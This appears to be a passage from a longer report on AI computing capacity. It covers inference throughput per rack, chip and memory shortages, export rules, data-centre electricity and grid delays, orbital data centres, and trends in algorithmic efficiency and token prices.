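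Serving many users at once uses the chip more efficiently, because fetching the weights once can produce a token for each user. Epoch AI calculated the effect in May 2026 for Kimi K2.6, a model with a trillion weights, on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. At half a byte each, the weights fill 500 gigabytes. The rack can move 576 terabytes a second, so fetching all the weights takes 0.87 milliseconds.

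Suppose that B requests arrive together, each with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. The time to complete them, in milliseconds, is the larger of

1.5B and 869 + 0.5B

The rack needs 1.5 milliseconds of arithmetic per request. It also needs 869 milliseconds to fetch the weights 1,000 times, once for each output token, and half a millisecond per request to fetch the KV caches. Only the larger figure counts, because the rack can read new requests while it writes answers to earlier ones. The formula gives these speeds:

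| Requests at once | Tokens per second, whole rack | Tokens per second, each request |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 109,000 | 1,090 |
| 400 | 374,000 | 940 |
| 870 | 667,000 | 770 |
| 1,740 | 667,000 | 380 |

Up to about 870 simultaneous requests, each additional request slows the others only slightly, and total output rises. Beyond that, the arithmetic circuits are fully busy, so doubling the number of requests halves the speed of each.

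Real racks fall short of these figures. Epoch AI compared its calculation with 111 published test runs and concluded that the chips reach about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed. Developers can recover some of the loss with speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them in one pass. Allowing for both the shortfall and speculative decoding, Epoch AI estimates that a rack generates about 400,000 tokens a second. The test runs used systems smaller than a full rack, so this figure is an extrapolation.

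### Why long contexts leave room for fewer instances

The KV cache grows with the context. For Kimi K2.6 it takes about 35 kilobytes per token, or 0.28 gigabytes for a context of 8,000 tokens and 4.5 gigabytes for one of 128,000. The rack has to fetch an instance's whole cache for every token that instance writes. Fetching the caches of about 1,800 instances with 8,000-token contexts, or 111 with 128,000-token contexts, takes as long as fetching the weights.

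Long contexts also need more arithmetic, because the model compares each token with all the earlier ones. Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. With 25,000 tokens of input, about 130 requests fully occupy the rack's arithmetic circuits, instead of 870.

Epoch AI's output figures for the world's GB200 and GB300 chips, given earlier, come from this calculation. The 3.4 million chips fill about 48,000 racks. The last column below divides the output by the number of racks and by the minimum speed of 35 tokens a second per user.

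| Input per request | Output tokens per second, all racks | Instances per rack |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 12,000 |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 3,600 |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 300 |

A rack that can answer 12,000 short questions at once can therefore run only about 300 instances that each have to read a large program or a long case file, as is common in expert work.

Epoch AI treats each request as a single exchange, whereas an agent may send 50 requests in a row with nearly the same history. A rack can keep the agent's KV cache between requests instead of processing the history again. This saves arithmetic but uses memory, so operators can reduce the load on the processors by buying more memory, as long as it is available. After loading the weights, a GB200 rack has room for roughly 2,900 caches of 4.5 gigabytes each.

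### Whether demand is outgrowing capacity

Epoch AI's figure of 3.4-fold annual growth in capacity refers to the chips' total arithmetic speed. Their memory bandwidth is growing 4.1-fold a year, but in the long run the slower-growing of the two limits how fast capacity can grow.

Demand appears to be growing faster. Google processes about 1.2 billion tokens a second, and the newsletter Exponential View estimates the total for all providers at about 5 billion. Both figures have been growing roughly tenfold a year. Both include input tokens, so if there are eight input tokens for every output token, the total for all providers is about 560 million output tokens a second, or about 3% of what the GB200 and GB300 chips could generate at short contexts.

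Epoch AI also estimated that software engineers would use 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second if those who use AI daily all used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple. At the longest contexts, that is 0.4 to 8 times the chips' capacity.

If demand grows tenfold a year and capacity grows 3.4-fold, the ratio of demand to capacity rises about 2.9-fold each year. A 36-fold surplus of capacity would then last a little over three years. If demand is at two-fifths of capacity, a 2.5-fold surplus, it would last about ten months.

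The demand figures are much less reliable than the supply figures. Nobody outside the providers knows how many of the tokens come from small, cheap models, and Google's total includes the summaries in its search results. The upper estimate for engineers rests on reports that some staff at Apple are allowed to spend up to $300 a day, and they may use far less. Some of the growth also happened only because providers cut prices.

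Another problem is that token counts measure use, which cannot exceed what the chips generate. If use grew tenfold while capacity for a fixed model grew 3.4-fold, providers must have switched to models that need less computing, served them more efficiently or put idle chips to work. The tenfold figure therefore doesn't show how fast demand for a large model at a constant price is growing, which is needed to forecast a shortage. A smaller problem is that the supply figure counts chips sold, and Epoch AI notes in its documentation of chip users that there is a lag before buyers can use them.

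### Usage limits and prices

By the spring of 2026 some providers were rationing use. Anthropic reduced its customers' quotas at peak hours and encouraged them to work at other times. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* reports that software developers saw such limits and the blocking of some outside tools as signs of a shortage. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic and Google have also rented chips from SpaceX, a direct competitor.

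Rental prices in the autumn suggest that chips remained scarce. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in October actual deals for Nvidia's H100, a design from 2022, were still at $2.74 an hour. The median advertised price was $3.53, so estimates based on advertisements would overstate the cost. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the B200 at $9.52 an hour on 28 November and the newer B300 at $10.85. The older H100 and H200 also rose that week, but one week's changes mean little.

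Epoch AI expected a shortage to raise the price of tokens from large models, but Anthropic cut the price of its Fable model by a fifth in November. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that paid token use rose 79% in a month while the average price fell 39%, so spending rose only 8%. Part of the fall may be due to customers moving to cheaper models, which lowers the average even if no provider cuts a price.

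Tokens can get cheaper even while chips are scarce, because better software and smaller models produce more tokens per chip. On this evidence, the shortage has limited how much the heaviest users can run at busy times but has not made AI work more expensive in general.

### How factories make an AI chip

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the processors in most AI chips, etching them on silicon discs called wafers. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of the HBM. A packaging plant then mounts the processor and the memory stacks on a common base, so that data travels only millimetres between them. TSMC calls its version of this process CoWoS. A shortage at any of these stages limits the number of finished chips.

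TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told reporters in June that demand exceeded what the company could supply, according to *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply* (Wang, 2026). In October the company expected supply to be even tighter in 2027, according to *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"* (박, 2026), an article in a Korean technology publication. In judging demand, TSMC considers whether customers have the money, buildings and electricity to use the chips they order, and it has sent people to the United States to check. It profits from confidence in AI, but it would also bear much of the loss if it built factories nobody needed.

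According to the same article, TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage a year. AI computing could still grow 3.4-fold because each generation of chips does more with the same area of silicon, and because AI has taken a growing share of the most advanced production.

AI's share of chip production cannot keep growing for long. High-performance computing, which includes AI, already brings in 68% of TSMC's revenue and smartphones 21%, according to Yicai's *台积电季度净利润创新高* (2026). If revenue roughly tracks production, switching all of TSMC's other production to high-performance computing chips would increase their output by only about half. Further growth would have to come from new factories and better chips.

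Yicai reports that TSMC expects to double its output of 2-nanometre chips, its most advanced, in 2027. 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*, counts nearly 25 TSMC construction projects worldwide. TSMC is installing equipment in a second plant in Arizona, which should start production in the third quarter of 2027. An additional 3-nanometre plant in Taiwan, announced in October 2026, should follow in the first half of 2028.

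Packaging capacity can expand faster than chip production. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that packaging was still in short supply in September. But packaging equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive, much less time than it takes to build a new chip factory. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, also by Chen, cites market rumours that output will reach 200,000 wafers a month or more in 2027.

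### The memory shortage

Memory is probably the scarcest component in late 2026. Rojas (2026) reports in *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October* that the price of an ordinary memory chip has set a record for 19 months in a row and more than doubled in a year, although the chip has not changed. All three major manufacturers acknowledge shifting production to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), according to *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS.

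SK Hynix's results also suggest that memory is scarce. Ganglani (2026) reports in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* that the company made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won on revenue of 104.6 trillion in the third quarter, a margin of 80%. Customers have already signed long-term agreements for more than half of its production in 2027 and 2028.

High prices alone aren't enough to tell which component is scarcest for AI. AI companies can outbid the makers of laptops and phones for memory, so part of the shortage falls on other industries. They compete largely with one another for the most advanced processors, and TSMC may ration its output among long-standing customers instead of charging the highest price it could get. The difference in scarcity between memory and processors could therefore be smaller than their prices suggest.

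New memory factories will not bring relief soon. A chip plant takes at least two years to build and equip, according to CIGI's *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone*. CSIS does not expect SK Hynix's planned plants to ease the shortage before late 2027. Industry executives forecast a longer wait:

| Who is forecasting | Worst period | End of the shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive of Team Group, a Taiwanese memory company | Until mid-2027 | Not before late 2028 |
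| SK Hynix | 2027 | Possibly not before 2030 |

*Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* (Herbst, 2026) reports the Team Group forecast, and *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage* (Roach, 2026) reports SK Hynix's. Both companies have reasons to predict a long shortage, since customers who expect one will pay more and sign longer contracts.

The shortage is also partly deliberate. The market research company IDC (2026) attributes it to both AI demand and "deliberate supply discipline" among manufacturers, who put profit ahead of volume. CIGI describes manufacturers as wary of building too much and causing another collapse in prices. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) also describes a risk of overcapacity later. If manufacturers were sure that demand would last, they could add more capacity, though still not within two years.

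### Who pays for the chips

Money may become a tighter limit than factories. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025, but tripling spending is far harder for the whole industry than for one company. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and faster growth in chip production would require dramatic economic changes. Three more years of tripling would raise annual spending from $1 trillion to $27 trillion, more than a fifth of the world's current output.

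Leading developers can increase their computing faster than the industry for a while by acquiring chips from others. The five developers described earlier had about 6.1 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) gives a world total of over 15 million, so the five held at most about 41%. Acquiring all the other chips would multiply their computing by about 2.5, which is less than one year's growth at the recent rate.

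Ganglani reports that SK Hynix's shares had fallen by just over half from their peak in mid-2026, because investors feared that data centre delays and poor returns would slow AI spending. In Korea and Japan, worries about higher interest rates added to the selling. Chip manufacturers still had more orders than they could fill in October. But factories that open in 2028 depend on investment decisions made now, so a loss of confidence would reduce chip supply even if demand later recovered.

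### Growth in chips and growth in experts

The capacity to run a given model doubles in less than seven months at a growth rate of 3.4-fold a year. The number of research doctorates that US universities award each year takes about 23 years to double, and the number of US physicians should rise by only 3% in a decade. The premise would therefore still hold if growth in capacity slowed severely. Capacity would double in under four years if it grew by just 20% a year, and in about 12 years if it grew by 6% a year, a rate within the historical range for TSMC's factories.

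Chips wear out or become obsolete much sooner than people retire, so AI depends more on steady production than a profession does. Suppose each chip lasts five years. With capacity growing 3.4-fold a year, about 71% of today's capacity is less than a year old. If factories kept adding that same amount each year, capacity would rise for four years to about 3.5 times its present level, after which new chips would only replace old ones.

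The number of instances grows in proportion to capacity only if the model stays the same. If developers move expert work to a model that needs twice as much computing per token, a 3.4-fold increase in capacity allows only 1.7 times as many instances. Longer contexts also reduce the number of instances that a given capacity can run. Customers make these changes because the results are better, so the supply of expertise may still grow faster than the number of instances.

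### Legal limits on who may use chips

Governments can also restrict chips that factories have already made. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The United States already restricted sales of such chips to China, but Chinese developers had been able to rent them in other countries.

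A rule of this kind changes who can use the chips but has little effect on how many exist. If a data centre in Southeast Asia turns away a Chinese customer, it can rent the same racks to somebody else, and the world's capacity to run models stays the same. The rule could still reduce that capacity somewhat if chips sat idle while their owners waited for licences. CIGI also warns that export controls and tariffs raise costs and lengthen delivery times throughout the chip industry.

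Government restrictions on chip access can limit the affected companies as severely as a physical shortage, and much sooner. Anyone can download the weights of Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, so operators in other countries can run as many instances as their chips allow. Moonshot itself may lose access to chips abroad. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses that access entirely. A government could lift such a restriction in a day, but memory factories would still take years to build.

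## Electricity and data-centre construction

A finished chip is useless until a data centre can power and cool it. The power system can fall short in several ways. It may generate too little energy over a year (measured in terawatt-hours, TWh). It may have too little power available at peak demand (measured in gigawatts, GW). Or it may have enough of both but lack a line or transformer big enough for a particular site.

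These shortages need not occur together. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports on 93 large AI sites with a projected capacity of around 50 GW. Running at full capacity all year, these sites would use at most about 440 TWh, or 1.5% of the 28,600 TWh that the world used in 2025 (IEA, *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*, 2026). But *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030* (Institution of Engineering and Technology) reports that 140 data centres proposed in the UK could also need 50 GW, which is 5 GW above the country's current peak demand.

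### Data centres' use of electricity to 2030

The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (IEA) projects 950 TWh for 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity. The agency's *World Energy Outlook*, published in November 2026, projects roughly 1,000 TWh under governments' stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

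The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) projects that data centres built mainly for AI will use about 465 TWh in 2030, more than three times as much as in 2025. This growth would account for at least two-thirds of the total increase in data-centre electricity use.

The world as a whole can generate enough electricity for data centres. Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* cites an IEA forecast that world electricity use will grow by about 1,100 TWh a year until 2030. All data centres together would account for slightly less than a tenth of that growth.

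The IEA bases its projection on the number of servers the industry expects to ship, so a shortage of memory would lower it just as a shortage of electricity would. Analysts estimate that factories can make enough high-bandwidth memory for at most about 25 GW of new AI servers a year through 2027, roughly the rate the IEA assumes.

Memory prices suggest that chips are a tighter limit than power grids for now. Prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, and buyers would hardly have paid that much if they had expected to lack the electricity to run the chips. Morales calls grids, not chips, the real bottleneck, and grids may become the tighter limit once new memory factories open.

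The projection implies slower growth in computing than in recent years. If AI data centres triple their electricity use in five years, it grows by about 25% a year. The IEA reports that leading AI chips have become 30% to 40% more efficient each year. If that continued, computing capacity would grow 1.6- to 1.75-fold a year, doubling about every 15 to 17 months. Epoch AI puts recent growth at 3.4-fold a year. If computing capacity kept growing that fast until 2030 and chips became 40% more efficient each year, AI data centres would need about 13,000 TWh that year, more than a third of the world's electricity.

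AI data centres used only 50% more electricity in 2025, although chip capacity has been more than tripling each year. Either computing per kilowatt-hour is rising faster than the IEA's figure, or many of the chips sold were not yet running. The true growth rate may lie between the rates implied by electricity use and by chip capacity. Even at the slower rate, capacity would double in less than 18 months, far faster than the expert workforce grows.

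### Electricity for one AI worker

The electricity that a human-equivalent worker needs for a day's work is

E = (P / R) × d

where P is the power of a rack of chips, R the number of tokens it generates per second and d the number of tokens in a working day. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips draws about 130 kilowatts. With short inputs it generates about 417,000 tokens a second, so each token takes 0.31 joules. A working day of 8 million tokens then takes 0.7 kilowatt-hours, about as much as a domestic oven uses in 20 minutes.

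Longer inputs slow the rack down but hardly reduce its power, so each token takes more energy. The table assumes that the workers run every day of the year:

| Input per request | kWh per worker per day | 10 million workers, TWh a year | 100 million workers, TWh a year | 1 billion workers, TWh a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 0.7 | 2.5 | 25 | 250 |
| 25,000 tokens | 2.3 | 8.4 | 84 | 840 |
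| 128,000 tokens | 28 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

Ten million AI workers would use well under the 465 TWh of electricity projected for AI data centres in 2030, whatever their tasks. A billion would also stay below that figure if they answered short questions, but with the longest inputs even 100 million would use as much as the IEA projects for all the world's data centres.

All these figures assume the high end of GPT-5's token use on timed tasks. At the low end, 800,000 tokens a day, they would be a tenth as large. Cooling and power distribution add 10% to 20% in the best large data centres. The bottom row is probably too high for agents, because it assumes that the rack processes all 128,000 tokens from scratch for every 1,000 it generates.

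The table also assumes that the racks are always full. OpenAI's hardware allows a rough check. At the end of 2025 the company had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity for the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, or about 1.1 kilowatts each. Epoch AI estimated that 480,000 of these were running models. They would draw about 520 megawatts and use 12.6 gigawatt-hours a day. If they generated 19 trillion tokens a day, 8 million tokens took about 5 kilowatt-hours, seven times the figure for short inputs on a full rack. Older chips, larger models and idle hours could easily explain the difference.

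The electricity an AI model uses depends heavily on the task. The IEA estimates that, for one model with 70 billion weights, the chips used 0.05 watt-hours to produce a short text answer and 50 watt-hours, a thousand times as much, to complete an agent's task with four to six rounds of reasoning. These estimates come from standardised tests rather than well-tuned commercial systems, so the ratio is more useful than the amounts.

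### Starting from the work to be done

A model published in 2026 works in the opposite direction. It begins with the amount of human work that AI might do and estimates the electricity from what customers pay for tokens. With its central values, the calculation for one working day is:

1. A day's work takes 12 million tokens, counting those the AI reads. At $1.40 per million, they cost about $17.
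2. About 60% of this, or $10, pays for running the AI.
3. About 12% of the running cost, or $1.20, pays for electricity.
4. At six cents per kilowatt-hour, $1.20 buys 20 kilowatt-hours.

A billion AI workers would use 5,000 TWh of electricity over 250 working days. To do as much work as all human workers, AI would need 20,000 TWh a year in the model's central estimate, about 70% of the world's current electricity use.

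The first version of this estimate was far higher, at $700 for a day's work, because it assumed 140 million tokens a day at $5 per million. A reader objected that real analyst work took far fewer tokens, and that most of them were text the model had recently processed, which developers sell at a steep discount. Revising both numbers cut the cost to about $17 a day. The objection was right for analyst work, but the same reader suspected that running a company or making high-level decisions would take many more tokens, and nobody has good data on this.

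The revised model still overstates electricity use because it relies on two different electricity prices. Its 12% share for electricity rests partly on an estimate that a one-gigawatt AI data centre spends $1.3 billion a year on electricity, which works out at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, but the model converts dollars into kilowatt-hours at six cents. Using 15 cents in both places reduces the estimated electricity use for a day's work from 20 kilowatt-hours to about eight, and for a billion workers from 5,000 TWh a year to about 2,000.

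This is close to the estimate from OpenAI's hardware, which gives 1,900 TWh a year for a billion workers running every day. Both estimates are rough, and they agree partly by luck. On these estimates, 100 million AI workers would need about 200 TWh a year, less than half of what the IEA expects AI data centres to use in 2030. A billion would need twice the IEA's projection for all data centres. That would be about 6% of the world's electricity in 2030, or less than two years of growth in world supply. More efficient chips would reduce the amount needed.

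### What a new data centre waits for

A local shortage can stop a data centre in a country with energy to spare. The IEA gives these waiting times:

| What the site needs | Typical wait |
|---|---|
| Transformers | 2 to 3 years |
| Gas turbines | About 5 years |
| Grid connection | As long as 5 to 10 years in many places |

A developer can wait for several of these at once, so the slowest, usually the grid connection, determines when the data centre can open. Before connecting a large user, the grid operator has to check that its lines and power stations can carry the extra load, and it may have to build new ones. Digital Realty, which builds and leases data centres, applied in 2019 to build one in Santa Clara, California. In late 2025 the finished building stood empty because the city's utility could not yet supply it with power.

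Speculative applications lengthen the wait for a grid connection. In Texas, large users were asking to connect 63 GW in December 2024 and over 230 GW by January 2026. Data centres made up about three-quarters of the 63 GW. The state's record demand is 85 GW. Developers will not build all of these projects, and the IEA warns that such queues are a poor guide to future demand, but the grid operator has to study serious and speculative requests alike. Many grid operators now ask for larger deposits or give priority to projects that are ready.

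Equipment makers have been slow to expand, while orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, according to the IEA. Crusoe, a data-centre developer, bypassed the established manufacturers and ordered 29 turbines from Boom Supersonic, a company set up to build airliners. Waits for transformers delay even projects that have no power station of their own, because any large site needs transformers to lower the grid's voltage to a level its equipment can use.

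The IEA says that the power density of AI servers rose 11-fold between 2020 and 2025 and will rise another fourfold by 2027, when one rack the size of a large refrigerator could draw as much power as 65 households at their peak. A hall built for ten-kilowatt racks can't take these without new wiring and cooling, so an operator with empty floor space may still be unable to install them.

Nearly all of the electricity turns into heat, which the cooling system must remove. Evaporating water is a cheap way to do this, using about 1.5 litres per kilowatt-hour of heat. A one-gigawatt site that relied entirely on evaporation would use about 35 million litres a day. Developers can avoid most of this water use by cooling with air or refrigeration, but this takes more electricity, particularly in hot weather, when the grid has the least spare capacity.

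In August 2025, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the site of Project Blue, a large data centre, after residents objected to its demand for water and power. The developer then proposed an air-cooled version outside the city. Cooling is therefore more often a problem of location and public consent than a limit on how many chips the world can run.

Permits can fail late in the process. The Prince William Digital Gateway in Virginia was to be one of the largest data-centre complexes in the world, but in August 2025 a judge voided its rezoning because the county had not given the public proper notice. The IEA cites figures showing that opponents or officials blocked or delayed 20 US projects worth $98 billion in the second quarter of 2025. Some of those projects will go ahead later or somewhere else, so the total overstates what the industry has lost.

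### Generating power on site

Developers who can't wait for a grid connection can build their own power stations, and the cost of electricity seldom stops them. The IEA puts the capital cost of an advanced AI data centre, including its computers, at $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, or $8,000 to $10,000 a year when spread over five years. At six cents per kilowatt-hour, supplying one kilowatt all year costs $526. Tripling the price of electricity would raise the combined annual cost of capital and electricity by only 10% to 12%, far less than the developer would lose by leaving the computers idle for a year.

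The AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, opened its Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024 after about four months of work. It used mobile gas turbines because the local grid could not supply enough power in time. Residents and environmental groups opposed the turbines because of air pollution. In July 2025 the county health department granted a permit for 15 of them.

Few projects can repeat this quickly, because new turbines take about five years to arrive. On-site plants also need spare capacity, since they have no grid to draw on when a turbine fails and AI computing can raise or lower a site's demand by more than half within a second. The IEA calculates that operators need 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre uses. Batteries can absorb the rapid swings, and the IEA expects data centres to have 20 to 25 GW of them by 2030.

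The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas plants to power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. If their capacity exceeds demand by 50%, these plants could supply 10 to 18 GW of steady demand, or 90 to 160 TWh a year. This is between a fifth and a third of the growth the IEA projects in electricity use by all data centres. But satellite images showed that developers had begun clearing land or building at only about a fifth of the planned US projects.

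Nuclear power will take longer. IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* counts 45 GW of agreements between data-centre operators and developers of small reactors, but the agreements are conditional, and the companies still have to build the reactors.

Gas will also be the main source of electricity for data centres that use the US grid. Kitson (2026) reports in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* that gas should supply around 60% of US data centres' electricity by 2030, while coal supplies nearly half of the electricity for AI data centres in China and renewables supply about 70% for data centres in the European Union. US utilities will therefore compete with data-centre developers for some of the same gas turbines.

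### Flexible demand and distant sites

Grids have spare capacity most of the time because engineers build them for the few hours of highest demand. A data centre that agrees to cut its electricity use in those hours can sometimes connect years earlier. If it shut down completely for 100 hours a year, it would lose just over 1% of its computing. In August 2025 Google made agreements with two US utilities to reduce some of its AI work when their grids are under strain.

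The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* (2026) reports that projects totalling more than 2,500 GW are stuck in connection queues worldwide, including power stations and batteries as well as large users. It estimates that flexible connections and better grid technology could make room for up to 1,600 GW. Flexibility helps with demand peaks and congested lines, but not with a site that has no line or a region that is short of energy all year.

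AI work is easier to postpone or move than most uses of electricity. Operators can pause a training run or a batch of reports due the next morning. They can send urgent requests to a data centre in another region if it holds the same model weights, whereas a hospital can't redirect its surgeons' work this way. But the other data centre needs idle chips, and few operators will keep many in reserve while chips are as scarce as they were in late 2026.

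Developers can build data centres where power is available, even if that is far from users. A signal takes about 0.16 seconds to travel 16,000 kilometres through optical fibre and back, which makes no difference to an AI agent that works for 45 minutes. The IEA counts almost 10 GW of planned data centres in the Middle East and more than 6 GW in Southeast Asia, with especially fast growth in Malaysia. Singapore, which stopped approving new data centres in 2019, has invited applications again, but only for 0.2 GW.

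*The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter article, reports the IEA's finding that data centres still cluster around population centres and fibre networks, even though running models now uses more energy than training them. Skilled staff, existing network connections and laws about where companies may store data favour these places. Remote regions also carry risks. The IEA notes that combatants have attacked data centres in conflict zones, and the war in the Middle East has damaged the region's energy industry. US licensing rules also limit where companies can install advanced chips.

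### Data centres in orbit

Some companies want to avoid the grid by putting chips on satellites, where solar panels can be in sunlight almost all the time. The start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying an Nvidia H100 in November 2025. Google announced the same month that it would test its own AI chips on two satellites by early 2027.

Cooling is harder in space than the low temperature suggests. With no air or water to carry heat away, a satellite can only radiate it. The power that a flat panel radiates from its two sides is

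P = 2εσAT⁴

where ε is the emissivity of the surface (how well it radiates compared with a perfect radiator), σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, A the panel's area and T its absolute temperature. At 60°C and an emissivity of 0.9, each square metre gets rid of about 1.25 kilowatts, ignoring heat absorbed from the Sun and the Earth. A 130-kilowatt rack would need about 100 square metres of radiator, and about 380 square metres of solar panels that convert a quarter of the sunlight into electricity. Together they would cover nearly two tennis courts, which is large but possible.

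Cost is a bigger obstacle. Suppose the rack, its panels and its radiators weigh three tonnes. At $1,500 per kilogram, a low price for a launch today, putting them in orbit would cost $4.5 million. On Earth, the rack's electricity for five years would cost about $340,000 at six cents per kilowatt-hour. The launch price would have to fall to about $110 per kilogram for the savings on electricity alone to cover it. Saving the cost of land, a building and a grid connection would justify a somewhat higher price, but a failed chip is hard to repair in orbit.

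Data centres in orbit are better suited to running copies of an AI model than to training one. A running copy exchanges little more than text with its user and can fit on one satellite, whereas the chips in a large training run must constantly exchange data with each other. But orbital data centres are too heavy to contribute much soon. At three tonnes per rack, one gigawatt of capacity would weigh about 23,000 tonnes, several times what all the world's rockets carry to orbit in a year. The IEA expects the industry to be adding about 20 GW of AI servers every year by 2030.

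## Efficiency gains and the limits set by physics

A data centre with a fixed number of chips and a fixed power supply can support more AI workers each year. Better software gets more tokens out of the same chips, and better training lets a small model do work that used to need a large one. When the operator replaces worn-out chips, the new ones do more arithmetic per dollar and per joule. Some of these gains could continue for decades, while others will probably slow sooner.

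### Effective compute

Effective compute is the amount of hardware computation multiplied by gains in the efficiency of the software that uses it. If a new method lets a model do the same job with a third of the arithmetic, its owner's effective compute triples without any new chips. Genewein and colleagues multiply three growth rates:

| Source of growth | Growth per year | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
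| Computing per dollar | 1.5-fold | Six decades of hardware improvement |
| Spending on hardware | 2.5-fold | The last decade |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 3-fold | Computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance |

The product is 11.25, rounded down to ten because each factor is uncertain. Tenfold growth every year for ten years would multiply effective compute by ten billion, enough to replace each instance running today with more instances than there are people.

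Recent hardware data suggest slower growth. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* also finds that computing per dollar rises about 1.5-fold a year, but the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The estimate above implies 3.75-fold growth (1.5 × 2.5). Combined with threefold annual algorithmic gains, the 2.5-fold rate would increase effective compute about 7.5-fold a year.

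Arithmetic speed is an incomplete measure of the capacity to run AI. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. Agents benefit from faster memory more than other AI uses do because they reread long histories.

Higher spending buys more copies without making each one cheaper. Excluding spending, the gains multiply to 4.5-fold a year (1.5 × 3), which Genewein and colleagues reduce to four. At that rate, a job that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost about $240,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Genewein and colleagues call this "cognitive industrialization", in which the mental work that today's models can do becomes a cheap, standard commodity even if models never improve.

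### How fast algorithms improve

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as a reduction in the training compute needed to reach a given capability. A developer with a better method can train an equally capable model with less compute, or a more capable one with the same amount.

Estimates of this progress differ widely. Studies of models up to 2023 found that the training compute needed to reach a given capability level fell about threefold a year. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, which puts many benchmarks on one scale, finds a fall of about sixfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds 16- to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025, by drawing a line through the models that set a new low for the training compute used to reach each capability level.

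A reader commenting on *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a forum copy of the same post, argued that a few inefficient models drive this result. Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3 used enormous amounts of compute to reach their scores despite weak methods, so any competent successor looks like a huge advance. The reply is persuasive, and the lower estimates are a better guide to what a developer with good methods can expect.

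If the three- to sixfold estimates are right, algorithms have improved about as fast as training compute has grown, which Epoch AI puts at fivefold a year since 2020 for leading language models. Epoch AI still considers scale the main driver of AI progress.

### Why prices fall faster than computing costs

The number of copies of a model that a chip can run depends on how efficiently the model runs, which researchers usually infer from prices. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimated how fast the cost of achieving a given score on each of three benchmarks fell between April 2024 and November 2025. It calculated cost by multiplying the tokens each model used by the lowest price on offer, and included only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score.

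| Benchmark | Yearly fall, all models | Open-weight models | Open-weight, adjusted for cheaper hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 5.3-fold | 4.6-fold | 3.2-fold |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 4.7-fold | 3.3-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 4.7-fold | Too few models | Too few models |

The overall estimate is that prices fell five- to tenfold a year. The software estimate rests on only 13 data points, and its 90% interval includes a rise in prices.

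Prices in the open-weight column are closest to the cost of computing, because anyone can run these models and competition keeps their price near that cost. The developer of a closed model can charge more until a rival appears. If a model costs $2 to run and sells for $8, a rival might force the price down to $2.50. Customers then pay less than a third of the old price, but running the model takes as much computing as before. With only $0.50 of margin left, the developer can't make another cut that large unless the running cost falls.

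Roodman and Emberson (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, find a faster fall in the price of AI since 2023, of 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculate that at this rate the price of AI falls as much in two months as the price of computing does in a year.

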